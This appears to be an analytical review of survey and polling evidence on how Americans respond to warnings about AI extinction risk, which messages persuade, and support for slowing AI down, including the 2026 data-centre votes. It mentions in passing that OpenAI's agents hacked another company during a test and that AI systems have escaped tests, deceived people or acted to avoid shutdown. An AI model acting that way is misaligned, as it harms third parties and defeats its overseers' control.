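The comparison is crude because a change on a scale of concern is not equivalent to a change in probability. Only Hoes and Gilardi's figures are differences from a control group. The others are before-and-after changes, which may partly reflect politeness and careless answers. Still, none of the changes is large. An hour with an author moved the Harvard audience no further than five headlines moved readers, though that audience had already heard much of the argument.

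### How long does the change last?

Most of these experiments measured people's views within minutes of the warning. Alexander asked his readers again a month later and found that about two thirds of the effect remained. Readers of every AI essay were still significantly more concerned than readers of the placebo.

The effect is surprisingly durable, but there are reasons for caution. One commenter counted 3,627 people in the first survey and only 2,347 in the second, and those who returned may have been more interested in the subject. Another suspected that some readers gave higher answers to please a blogger they liked, and wondered whether someone "less beloved" would get the same result. The same wish to please could also have raised their answers a month later.

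Other research on persuasion has found much faster decay. In the experiments in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), people discussed various issues with an AI or a human persuader. The AI shifted their views by 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation, but by only 1.9 points at a later follow-up. The effect of human persuaders fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

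The two rates imply very different lasting effects for a warning about AI. If two thirds of the 0.28-point effect in Hoes and Gilardi's first study lasted, about 0.19 points would remain. If the effect faded as quickly as that of the AI persuader, about 0.04 points would remain, which could easily go undetected even in a survey of several thousand people.

Outside experiments, people may hear a new warning before the effect of the last one has faded. This could help explain the recent rise in awareness in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. An experiment could send one group a weekly warning for two months and another group unrelated news, then question both groups three months after the last message.

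## Why do some people reject or ignore the warnings, and which messages reach them?

Some people who hear that AI could end humanity think the claim is false. Others believe it and carry on as before. In the poll Jain reported, for example, a quarter of American voters thought extinction from AI likely but did not put AI among their top issues. Better evidence might persuade people who think the claim is false, but it would have little effect on those who already believe it.

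### What people who disagree say

In late May 2023, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Prominent AI researchers and executives signed it. Rethink Priorities polled American adults online about the statement on June 2 and 3. Its report, *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, found that 59% agreed and 26% disagreed.

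To find out why people disagreed, the organisation recruited 1,101 new respondents on Prolific and asked them to explain their answers briefly in their own words. One researcher grouped the 342 explanations from people who disagreed by theme, and another reviewed this and coded them again. An explanation could count towards several themes. The researchers coded only what people had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" would not count as denying that AI could cause extinction.

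| Reason | Share of those who disagreed | Share of everyone asked |
|---|---|---|
| Other problems matter more | 36% | 11% |
| AI won't cause extinction | 23% | 7% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% | 7% |
| Humans will keep AI under control | 9% | 3% |
| AI has benefits | 9% | 3% |
| AI is not capable of harm, for example because it has no feelings | 5% | 2% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% | 1% |

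About half of those who disagreed with the statement said that other problems matter more, that AI is not a threat yet, or both. A person can believe either and still think that AI might become dangerous one day. Many objected to the comparison with nuclear war, and one wrote, "It's not nuclear war bad". Rethink Priorities points out that such people might still support action on AI. They may have understood the statement to mean that AI is as important as nuclear war, while others took it to mean only that AI belongs on the same list.

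Respondents named climate change especially often as a more important problem. This may explain why 43% of the younger half of respondents (roughly those under 30) said other problems matter more, compared with 28% of the older half. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but the researchers compared many groups and reasons, so they want a larger study to confirm it.

People who said "not yet" often treated AI's limits at the time as enough reason not to worry. One couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. Few people would wait for a danger to arrive before preparing for it, so these respondents probably also assumed there would be time to react. Their examples are more than three years old. Someone who judged AI by Siri in 2023 may feel differently after OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026, or may just expect the danger to come a few years later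 than they did before.

Only about 30 people said humans would stay in control. Some thought AI could do only what people programmed it to do, and one didn't see why people couldn't just shut off the computer. Another reasoned that companies clearly control their AI because most have blocked illegal or sexual content. But a company can train a chatbot to avoid one kind of answer without knowing how it will behave in untested situations.

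The belief in human control is much more common than those 30 answers suggest. In the Wisconsin survey, 42% agreed that generative AI can only do what humans tell it to do. Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that just under half of Americans correctly judged AI's ability to deceive people, and fewer correctly judged its ability to act to avoid a shutdown. The institute has called for a pause in AI development and presumably decided which answers counted as correct, so others should check these results. Still, the results suggest that many people hold the belief without thinking of it as their reason for disagreeing with a warning.

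People may also not know their real reasons. The statement invites people to compare AI with other dangers, so a woman who distrusts technology companies might write that climate change is more urgent. If someone convinced her that AI was equally urgent, she might find another objection. Rethink Priorities acknowledges this problem. It also did not weight the answers to represent the country. The percentages are therefore best read as a rough guide to which objections are common.

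### What people bring up by themselves

In April 2026, YouGov used an AI interviewer to hold 1,184 conversations with American adults. The interviewer began each conversation by asking what the person would say to the leaders of the world's biggest AI companies, and asked no more than 12 questions in total. Everyday uses came up in 63% of the conversations, companies' motives and trustworthiness in 32%, work in 29%, privacy in 21% and long-term existential risk in 20%.

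Existential risk had the most negative tone of the 13 themes YouGov identified, and people who mentioned it did so nearly six times each on average. They may have repeated it because it worried them, but the interviewer based follow-up questions on earlier answers and may have kept bringing them back to the subject. The theme was also very broad. YouGov's example is a man who expected AI to affect society more than the Industrial Revolution, nuclear power and the internet combined, which an investor enthusiastic about AI might also expect.

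The opening question probably also encouraged comments about companies. YouGov warns that its sample is not representative, since everyone in it had agreed to talk to an AI, and people who want nothing to do with AI presumably declined. But the interviews suggest that people may ignore warnings partly because they know AI mainly as something useful. One woman over 55 used it for shopping lists, and for advice when her daughter went to the emergency room. A prediction that the same technology will kill everyone must be hard to connect with that experience.

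People also dislike AI for many reasons unrelated to extinction. Axios' *An AI hate wave is here* (2026) attributes the backlash to worries about jobs, electricity prices, the environment and the rich getting richer. It describes a crowd booing a property executive who called AI "the next Industrial Revolution" in a graduation speech. Some of the people booing may have feared extinction, but graduates looking for a first job had a more immediate concern.

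### Do people trust those who warn?

When the head of an AI company says that AI could kill everyone, listeners may wonder why he is still building it. He might believe he can make it safer than his rivals would. He might also be advertising how powerful his product is, or hoping for rules that would suit his company, such as licences that small competitors can't afford.

In September 2026, the pollster Public First surveyed 2,064 American adults online for Politico. Landymore (2026), in *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI*, reports that 26% thought AI leaders were warning about existential risk as a marketing stunt. Cumhuriyet's *ABD'liler yapay zekanın günün birinde insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish newspaper report on the same poll, says that about half saw the warnings as sincere or sincerely believed them. The Turkish could mean either that respondents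 thought the leaders believed the warnings or that respondents believed the warnings themselves.

People can think AI leaders are sincere without believing their warnings. Landymore takes the 26% as a sign that the public largely believes what AI leaders are saying, but some of the other 74% may have had no opinion, and others may have thought the leaders were sincere but wrong. Another question in the poll provides better evidence. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* reports that 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI could destroy humanity, and Landymore reports that 22% saw very little risk or none.

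The timing of the interviews may have made the leaders look more sincere. The interviews began the day after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay calling on American AI companies to cooperate in slowing down, and a company that asks to slow its own work looks less like it is advertising. Even people in the industry have been suspicious of each other's warnings. Axios' *AI labs don't seem to care that consumers hate them* (2026) reports that Amodei repeated a warning about mass unemployment in the spring, just after his company had announced a powerful model that only a few partners could use. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, called this "fear-based marketing". In September he endorsed Amodei's call to slow down.

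There is very little survey evidence on whether people think AI leaders want favourable rules. Neither report on the Politico poll mentions this motive as a possible answer. A pollster could easily add it and let people choose more than one motive, since AI leaders can fear their products and also notice that their fear impresses investors.

General distrust of the companies is much better documented. Public Citizen lists an August 2023 poll in which 82% of American voters did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports a June 2025 survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries. In that survey, 42% thought AI developers did not have the public's interests and safety in mind, and 33% thought they did. Gallup (2026) reports that Americans have since become less likely to trust businesses to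 use AI responsibly.

People who distrust AI companies may still believe their warnings. IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that trust in institutions affects how people see a technology more than knowledge does. Its example is genetically modified food. About 88% of scientists in one survey considered it safe, but by 2014 only 37% of Americans did. In that case, distrust made people doubt reassurances. When an AI company warns about its own product, however, someone who thinks the company is greedy and careless may find the warning more believable. The same person would probably not believe the company if it then claimed to have the danger under control. In a September 2026 poll reported by The Straits Times, 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not gone far enough to prevent serious harm.

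### The case for rejecting the warnings

Sceptics argue that people are right to discount a warning that benefits the person who gives it. *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (Serazio, 2026) argues that talk of extinction can also advertise the technology's extraordinary power. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) adds that such talk implies only a few companies can build AI safely, which helps those companies raise money even though it frightens customers.

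An example with invented numbers shows how far this argument goes. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is a serious danger to humanity. She expects a company leader to warn about it with a probability of 0.9 if the danger is real, and of 0.6 if it isn't, because warnings impress investors. After hearing him, she should think:

chance of danger = (0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 0.14

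If she thought he had nothing to gain, and had only a 0.1 probability of warning about an unreal danger, the same warning should raise her estimate to 50%. Suspicion is therefore a good reason for her to change her mind only slightly. It would be a reason to think AI is safer than she thought before only if companies were *less* likely to warn about real dangers than unreal ones.

She could look for people with less to gain. That September, an Anthropic researcher quit and, according to Landymore, accused the company of "gambling with our lives". This is hard to explain as marketing. A sceptic can still reply that people who think AI will be enormously powerful are more likely to work at an AI company. If so, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

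Some sceptical arguments do not depend on anyone's motives. One of Rethink Priorities' respondents remembered writing a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, which had not happened 39 years later. A long run of false alarms is a good reason to distrust anyone who gives a date, but a weaker reason to think the danger will never come, because the computers of 1984 could do very little harm whatever their goals were. Another respondent thought people were in more danger from governments using AI against their own citizens. Both dangers could be real, but a country with limited money and attention still has to decide how to divide them between the two.

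A sceptic can also accept that AI systems have escaped tests and broken into computers, and still think that is far from killing everyone. This is a good objection to people who are nearly certain of extinction, but it is less effective against the CAIS statement, which says only that the risk deserves priority. Most homeowners buy insurance even though few expect a fire. Whether a precaution is worthwhile then depends on how much people must give up for it. Paying for independent safety tests might be worth it even if the chance of disaster is 1%, whereas giving up a technology that could cure diseases would require much stronger evidence.

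### Testing messages about jobs, children and extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues accept that AI could cause extinction, but they don't think talking about extinction will create a public movement. They want campaigners to talk about harms closer to daily life. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans to see which would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their local representative. They recruited participants from five online panels, using quotas, and weighted the answers by characteristics such as age, education and vote.

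Participants compared 18 messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly chosen messages, and participants picked the most and least compelling. On average, each person saw each message about three times.

This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents people from giving every message a high rating. Trippenbach and colleagues don't give their formula, but a simple version is:

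score = (times chosen as most compelling − times chosen as least compelling) / times shown

If a message appears 1,000 times and people choose it as the most compelling 300 times and the least compelling 200 times, it scores +0.10. Random choices would give a score of about zero.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and those about children also did very well, with the most consistent scores across the three messages. Those about weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal. People more often chose messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling. Existential risk came last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, but fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24.

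These scores compare messages with each other, but they do not show how many people any message would move to act. A participant could prefer the message on jobs and never sign a petition, and the message on existential risk could come last and still persuade plenty of people. The researchers could have measured action more directly by showing each person one message and then offering a real petition to sign.

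Their own focus groups give another reason for caution about jobs. Participants cared deeply about their work, but they rarely connected the threat with politics and often thought it was up to them to retrain. Someone could therefore take a message about AI and jobs seriously and respond by enrolling in an evening course rather than joining a movement.

Three messages are also very few to represent a theme. One mental health message, in which someone describes AI as a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real, did so badly that it pulled the theme's average below zero. Without it, the average was zero. The result for existential risk could similarly depend on its three particular messages, although the researchers found that a message's theme mattered more than its style.

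### Why did extinction come last?

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological explanations. One comes from terror management theory, which holds that people protect their self-esteem and worldview by avoiding or dismissing reminders of death. If this is right, the message "everyone dies" gets people's attention and then drives them away.

Another explanation is that people underestimate exponential growth. Something that doubles every year is 32 times as large after five years. A person who expects it to grow each year by the same amount as in the first would predict that it will be only six times as large. Someone who makes this mistake about AI may think society has decades to prepare when it has much less time, and may find a scenario of rapid progress absurd.

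The last explanation is the self-reference effect, in which people remember information better when they can relate it to themselves. Most people have had a job and many have children, so they can relate to warnings about jobs or children more easily than to warnings about an AI takeover, which nobody has lived through.

The message test did not measure any of these mechanisms, and some of its results fit them poorly. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, but they did better than messages about inequality, which need not mention death. Focus group participants also kept bringing up the suicides of two teenagers, Sewell Setzer and Adam Raine, as examples of the worst AI could do. Perhaps people avoid thinking about their own deaths more than about other people's, but that difference would need a separate test.

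Nobody checked whether participants who understood exponential growth liked the extinction messages better. A message about losing jobs to AI also depends on how quickly AI improves, so poor intuition about growth should have weakened that message too.

Personal relevance fits the results better. But people without children ranked the messages about children second, and people aged 65 and over were among those most engaged by messages about jobs, though many of them must have retired. They may have been thinking of their children and grandchildren. But if relevance extends to everyone a person cares about, extinction would seem relevant too.

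Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for these mechanisms in the case of AI. A simpler explanation is that many people found extinction implausible, as nearly a quarter of those who disagreed with the CAIS statement did. Others may have believed in the danger but doubted that a petition would help. An experiment could distinguish between these explanations by teaching half of the participants about exponential growth, or by describing the same disaster with and without any mention of death.

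The researchers also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" remained very low even after the CAIS statement, while searches for "AI regulation" rose in August 2025 along with news about Adam Raine's suicide. This suggests that one boy's death interested people in regulation more than the warnings of hundreds of experts had. But counting searches for "AI extinction" may miss frightened people who search for "will AI kill us" instead, and the researchers consider search data a limited guide to lasting concern.

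Their claim that there was no strong evidence of growing concern about existential risk already looks dated, because that concern has recently risen in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys. The message test took place before the incidents of 2026, so its extinction messages could not mention the attack by OpenAI's agents, which horrified many people in Engagious's focus groups. A new test should include that attack, since it is a concrete story about AI escaping control.

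### Nearby harms or the whole danger?

The argument for starting with nearby harms is partly about how laws get passed. Trippenbach and colleagues think politicians will not stand up to a powerful industry unless voters care about AI, and that voters will care sooner about their jobs and children. A campaign against chatbots that encourage suicide could win rules requiring safety tests before release, independent audits and whistleblower protection. Regulators could later use the same rules and skills against catastrophic risks. The researchers compare this to how separate worries about air quality, wildlife and energy grew into environmental policy.

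They admit that the process could stall. Parliament might respond to a teenager's death with an age limit for chatbots, and everyone might then consider the problem solved. They therefore want campaigners to present each harm as evidence that AI needs broader rules.

Campaigners who prefer to talk openly about extinction can reply that a message about one danger wins support for remedies to that danger. A factory worker who fears for his job may be satisfied with generous unemployment pay, and a mother who worries about her children may be satisfied with parental controls. Neither measure would stop a company from training a system that it can't control. Even mandatory tests before release might come too late, since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems *during* a test. Rethink Priorities makes the related point that comparing AI with nuclear war may annoy people, but also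 makes them less likely to mistake a warning about extinction for one about job losses.

It may also be dishonest for a campaigner who worries mainly about extinction to talk only about jobs, because she is hiding her main reason for wanting new laws. If voters find out, they may trust her as little as they trust the companies. This objection is weaker if she also cares about jobs and says openly that they are not her greatest worry.

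The two approaches can be combined. Senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump, headlined the "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington in September 2026. According to Common Dreams, Sanders complained that a handful of very rich people were making nearly all the decisions about AI while the public had almost no say. People who fear losing their jobs and people who fear extinction could both agree with that. In the message test, however, messaging about inequality did poorly overall and appealed most to people aged 25 to 34.

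Trippenbach and colleagues suggest two audiences that they think would be especially easy to mobilise. In the five-country survey, they asked people to place themselves between 15 pairs of opposing statements, then used software to sort them into 20 groups. They chose the two audiences from these groups partly for their willingness to take civic action, which helps explain why both seem ready to act. The "Tech-Positive Urbanites" worry a great deal about their own jobs. The "World Guardians" feel less exposed at work and worry more about society, including AI's role in war. A message about jobs might suit the urbanites better than the guardians, but the published results of the message test don't include separate scores for these groups.

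An experiment could address the main disagreement by testing how different messages affect what people want done. Researchers could randomly assign people to read about jobs, children or extinction, then ask them to divide a fixed budget between retraining workers, protecting children online and independently inspecting AI companies. If the message about jobs increased spending on inspections as much as the one about extinction did, that would support the hope that concern about nearby harms can spread. If the money went to retraining instead, campaigners who start with jobs would need another way to win support for inspections.

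## Do people want AI development slowed, and how firmly?

Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, and a smaller majority say slowing it down would be good. Very few want to stop it, and hardly anyone calls AI the main reason for their vote.

By September 2026, much of the bad news about AI was coming from the companies that build it. OpenAI's agents had attacked another company over the summer, an Anthropic researcher had quit over safety fears, and the heads of both companies had called for a slower pace. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic scientist, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within the next decade at more than 10%, according to The Straits Times. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Donald Trump opposed slowing down because he worried China would gain an advantage.

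### The September polls

Reuters and Ipsos surveyed 1,277 American adults online in the four days ending September 20, and 69% said they had followed the news that major AI companies were calling for a slowdown and more oversight.

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, polled 2,140 adults from September 24 to 28, using a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports the main results and a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points.

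| Poll | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down AI development would be a good thing | 55% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Slowing down AI development would be a bad thing | 13% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Safe and responsible development matters more than staying ahead of other countries | 73% |
| Reuters/Ipsos | Staying ahead matters more | 23% |
| AP-NORC | AI is developing too quickly | 64% |
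| AP-NORC | AI is developing too slowly | 8% |
| AP-NORC | Keeping AI under human control should be a very or extremely important government priority | About 80% |

In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 32% were unsure about a slowdown or didn't answer. Even if all of them had opposed it, the 55% in favor would still be a majority. Nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll chose "too fast", "too slow" or "about right", so it probably included answers from many people who would otherwise have said they weren't sure.

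Some of the 64% who answered "too fast" might still oppose any particular law to slow AI down, just as someone may think cars go too fast down their street and still vote against speed bumps.

Human control is even easier to support, because hardly anyone would call it unimportant. Respondents answered the question without being told what the government would have to do or what it would cost. About as many people wanted the government to prioritize protecting workers, so human control was one of two leading concerns.

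### Is opinion moving?

The Reuters/Ipsos poll found that 39% of Americans thought AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36% in August. This was the highest figure since the poll began asking in March, but a three-point rise is weak evidence that opinion had changed.

If the August poll also had about 1,277 respondents, the margin of error on the difference is:

1.96 × √( (0.36 × 0.64) / 1,277 + (0.39 × 0.61) / 1,277 ) ≈ 0.038

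The rise is three points, give or take 3.8, and could easily be due to chance. Each poll would have needed about 2,000 people for a three-point rise to be statistically significant. The record high of 39% adds little evidence of a real rise, because chance is likely to have pushed up the highest of several readings.

Comparing different polls can be even more misleading. In October, a poll by ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos found that 57% of Americans thought AI was bad for society, as The Pulse of NH reports, compared with 39% in the September poll. But in September, half the respondents were unsure or didn't answer, while in October almost everyone took a side. Among people who took a side, 78% were negative in September and 58% in October. The two polls are therefore not reliable evidence that Americans turned against AI or that they warmed to it.

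If there was a real rise, its cause would still be unclear. Warnings and incidents reached the public within a few weeks of each other. The attack by OpenAI's agents made it easier to believe the company leaders who called for a slowdown, and their warnings may have led people to see the attack as a sign of worse to come. Americans were also arguing about data centres, and candidates were campaigning for the November midterm elections.

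Comparing the 69% who had followed the calls for a slowdown with everyone else wouldn't solve the problem, because people who are already worried are more likely to follow such news. A better test would randomly assign people to read about the attack, the warnings, both or neither.

### Support for slowing is not new

Most Americans already favoured slowing AI down in 2023, before the incidents of 2026. In that year's AIMS survey, 71% supported government regulation to slow AI development, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans, and 69% supported a ban on sentient AI. A 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute found that 72% of American voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

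The organizations that wrote these questions had their own interests. The AI Policy Institute campaigns for government action against the dangers of AI, so a poll showing strong public support was useful to it. The Sentience Institute, which runs AIMS, is more interested in how people treat machines, and someone might support a ban on sentient AI to protect either people or the machines.

Still, two organisations with different aims got similar results, so it's unlikely that either created a majority through its choice of wording. The 2026 polls, which news organisations commissioned, also found majorities, of 55% and 64%. These figures are lower than the 72% from 2023, but they don't show that support has fallen, because the questions and the treatment of undecided people differed.

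People can support a ban on sentient or superhuman AI without wanting to stop AI completely, which very few people wanted in the CBS/YouGov poll of September 2026. Most people would lose nothing they use today under such a ban. A woman who relies on a chatbot to write invoices, for example, could keep using it. Support for these bans is therefore a poor guide to how much people would sacrifice for safety.

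### China, medicine and jobs

Competition with China is one of the main arguments against slowing down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, more than three times as many Americans put safety first as put staying ahead first, but the safety option didn't mention slowing down, so choosing it didn't necessarily mean rejecting that argument. At least 18% of respondents must have chosen safety without saying that a slowdown would be good, and they may have hoped that AI could be both safe and fast.

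CBS News reports that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. They can also want a slowdown without contradicting themselves if they expect China to slow down too, or if they believe America is far enough ahead to slow down and keep its lead. Otherwise they will have to choose between the two, and none of these polls included a question about that choice. A pollster could ask whether America should slow down even if China then built the most powerful AI.

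The Chinese public may feel less need for a joint slowdown. The Korea Times' *Mapping AI resistance* (2026) reports an Ipsos survey in which 85% of respondents in China saw more benefits than drawbacks in AI products and services, compared with 38% in the United States and a similar share in Britain. These figures don't measure support for slowing down, because people can like current AI products and still worry about future ones. The same article cites a survey in which AI researchers educated in Asia saw a higher risk of catastrophe than those educated in North America or Europe.

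Medical benefits could also make people hesitate to slow AI development. CBS News says that most Americans think AI can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs, which helps explain why so few want to stop it. They are less enthusiastic about AI in their own doctor's office. CBS News' *Americans wary of AI in healthcare for diagnoses and insurance claims* describes a June 2026 Pew survey of more than 3,400 adults, in which 37% said AI would improve health outcomes and almost as many said it could reduce the quality of care.

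A patient can look forward to a new cancer drug and still not want a machine to diagnose her. Citing new cures would therefore probably be a more persuasive argument against slowing AI down than citing faster appointments. Naming one disease and stating how many years a slowdown would delay its cure might persuade even more people, but nobody can make that forecast with much confidence.

Worries about jobs mostly increase support for slowing AI development, and they predate the incidents of 2026. Newsmax's *Reuters/Ipsos Poll* (2025) reports that in August 2025, 71% of 4,446 American adults were concerned that AI would put too many people out of work permanently. In the October 2026 poll by ABC News and its partners, 65% saw a high risk that AI would eliminate many jobs, about twice as many as saw a high risk of human extinction.

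Many people who want a slowdown may therefore want time to retrain more than time to test whether AI systems are safe. Their support could weaken if the government offered generous help to people who lost their jobs. It could also grow quickly if unemployment rose, even if there were no further cases of AI systems disobeying people.

In the same October poll, more people said AI was good for them personally (50%) than said it was good for society (42%). But people who benefit from AI don't necessarily oppose rules for it. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly uses AI to create assignments but is frustrated by Trump's opposition to regulation and worried about what AI does to children.

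### Differences between the parties

Majorities of both parties think AI is developing too fast, but Democrats are more worried than Republicans. The last row of the table comes from an August 2026 survey of 1,000 adults described in Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026).

| Answer | Source | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
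| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | | 54% |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 58% | 47% |
| High risk of human extinction from AI | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Oppose data centres in their own community | Talking Points Memo | 76% | 67% | 52% |

The parties agree much more about what the government should do. Labow found that similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They differed more on the environment and on competition with other countries. Most people in both parties also thought the federal government was doing too little to regulate AI, according to *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report on the October poll by iDNES.cz.

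This agreement could break down. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", and people who know little about a subject often take their views from politicians they like. Democrats could also support a slowdown partly because he opposes it. But so far, many Republicans disagree with him about AI, and only 31% of all Americans approve of how he has handled it.

Neither party has benefited much from this. When AP-NORC asked which would handle AI better, 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more and 39% trusted neither. Most respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, so many Americans apparently want the government to regulate AI but don't expect it to do this well.

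Income may divide Americans as much as party does. In a 2025 Quinnipiac poll reported by The Korea Times, 60% of people in households with incomes above $200,000 thought AI would do people more good than harm in their day-to-day lives, compared with 26% in households below $50,000. Wealthier people may own shares in technology companies or have jobs that AI makes easier, so they could lose more from a slowdown. They also have more influence over whether one happens.

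### Where AI ranks when people vote

Polls from the 2026 midterms seem to disagree wildly about how much AI mattered:

| Poll | What voters said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cygnal, after the election | AI was what drove their vote | 1% |
| NBC News, October | AI data centres were the country's most important issue | 3% |
| NBC News exit poll | Data centres were "crucial" in their vote for Congress | 23% |
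| NBC News exit poll | Data centres were a "major" factor, though not crucial | 33% |

The first figure comes from *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), which quotes the head of Cygnal, a Republican polling firm. The second comes from Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026), and the other two come from *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin).

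Most of the disagreement comes from the type of question. When pollsters ask for the single most important issue, voters will name AI only if it matters more to them than the price of food. Voters asked how much data centres mattered can call them crucial and say the same about food, immigration and health care. A farmer whose electricity bill has doubled could truthfully tell one pollster that the economy is his main issue and another that data centres were crucial.

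A poll can also leave AI out of its answer options. The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026) reports that in CNN's exit poll, 39% of voters named the economy as their top concern, 32% democracy and 14% immigration. Health care, foreign policy and crime made up the remaining 15%. AI was apparently not an option, so the poll doesn't show that nobody cared about it.

The low figures still show that AI is far from a top concern for most voters, as in the poll Jain reported, but they don't rule out a political effect. After the election, Cygnal also asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on. Mills reports that AI companies and data centres ranked alongside health insurers and drug companies, which Americans have complained about for much longer.

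### Votes against data centres

In November 2026, some Americans voted on 41 local ballot measures about data centres, which AI depends on. The side opposed to development won 40 of them. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers. The exception was in Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement for data centres and other developments. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor, said in a Newsweek discussion that Democratic and Republican areas had voted in much the same way.

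These results are stronger evidence of firm views than a poll, because voters knew their votes could have consequences. Some may have given up jobs or tax revenue for their town. But most of the country had no such measure on the ballot, and places where people had organised to get one were probably already more hostile to data centres.

The votes are also weaker evidence of support for slowing AI than they may seem. The researchers behind the August survey asked people to explain their opposition to data centres in their own words:

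- 28% mentioned damage to the environment, such as the use of scarce water.
- 15% mentioned their quality of life, including noise.
- 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or the industry.
- 10% mentioned higher utility bills.

One of those who distrusted AI wanted it "proven safe" before anyone used it on a massive scale, which is close to what AI safety specialists ask for. Most of the other objections would apply equally to a large factory. Many of these opponents might change their minds if a company built a silent data centre, used no local water and paid for its own power station, even if it trained a dangerous system there.

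Opposition to data centres was also linked to planning to vote for Democrats. In the August survey, 48% of those who opposed data centres planned to vote for the Democratic House candidate and 25% for the Republican. Some link remained after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographics. But people who opposed data centres may also have been angrier about prices or Trump, which could have affected their vote regardless of their views on AI.

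By contrast, Reason reports that Democrats who featured data centres in their campaign advertisements tended to do worse than those who didn't. It suggests that so many candidates had turned against data centres that Democrats could no longer stand out by opposing them. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more likely to pick a subject that appealed to Republicans, in which case they would have done worse whatever their advertisements featured.

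Politicians evidently thought the issue mattered. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, had said his state would be the "epicenter of AI development". As the backlash grew, he announced Texas would stop issuing new permits for data centres. He lost his election to a Democrat who attacked the pause as too weak. An issue can affect politicians even if few voters rank it as their top issue, because a candidate in a close race has little reason to defend data centres when three quarters of voters don't want them near their homes.

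Voters have a harder time putting the same pressure on AI companies over safety. A town council can refuse to let a company build a data centre, but it has no say over how quickly OpenAI trains its next model.
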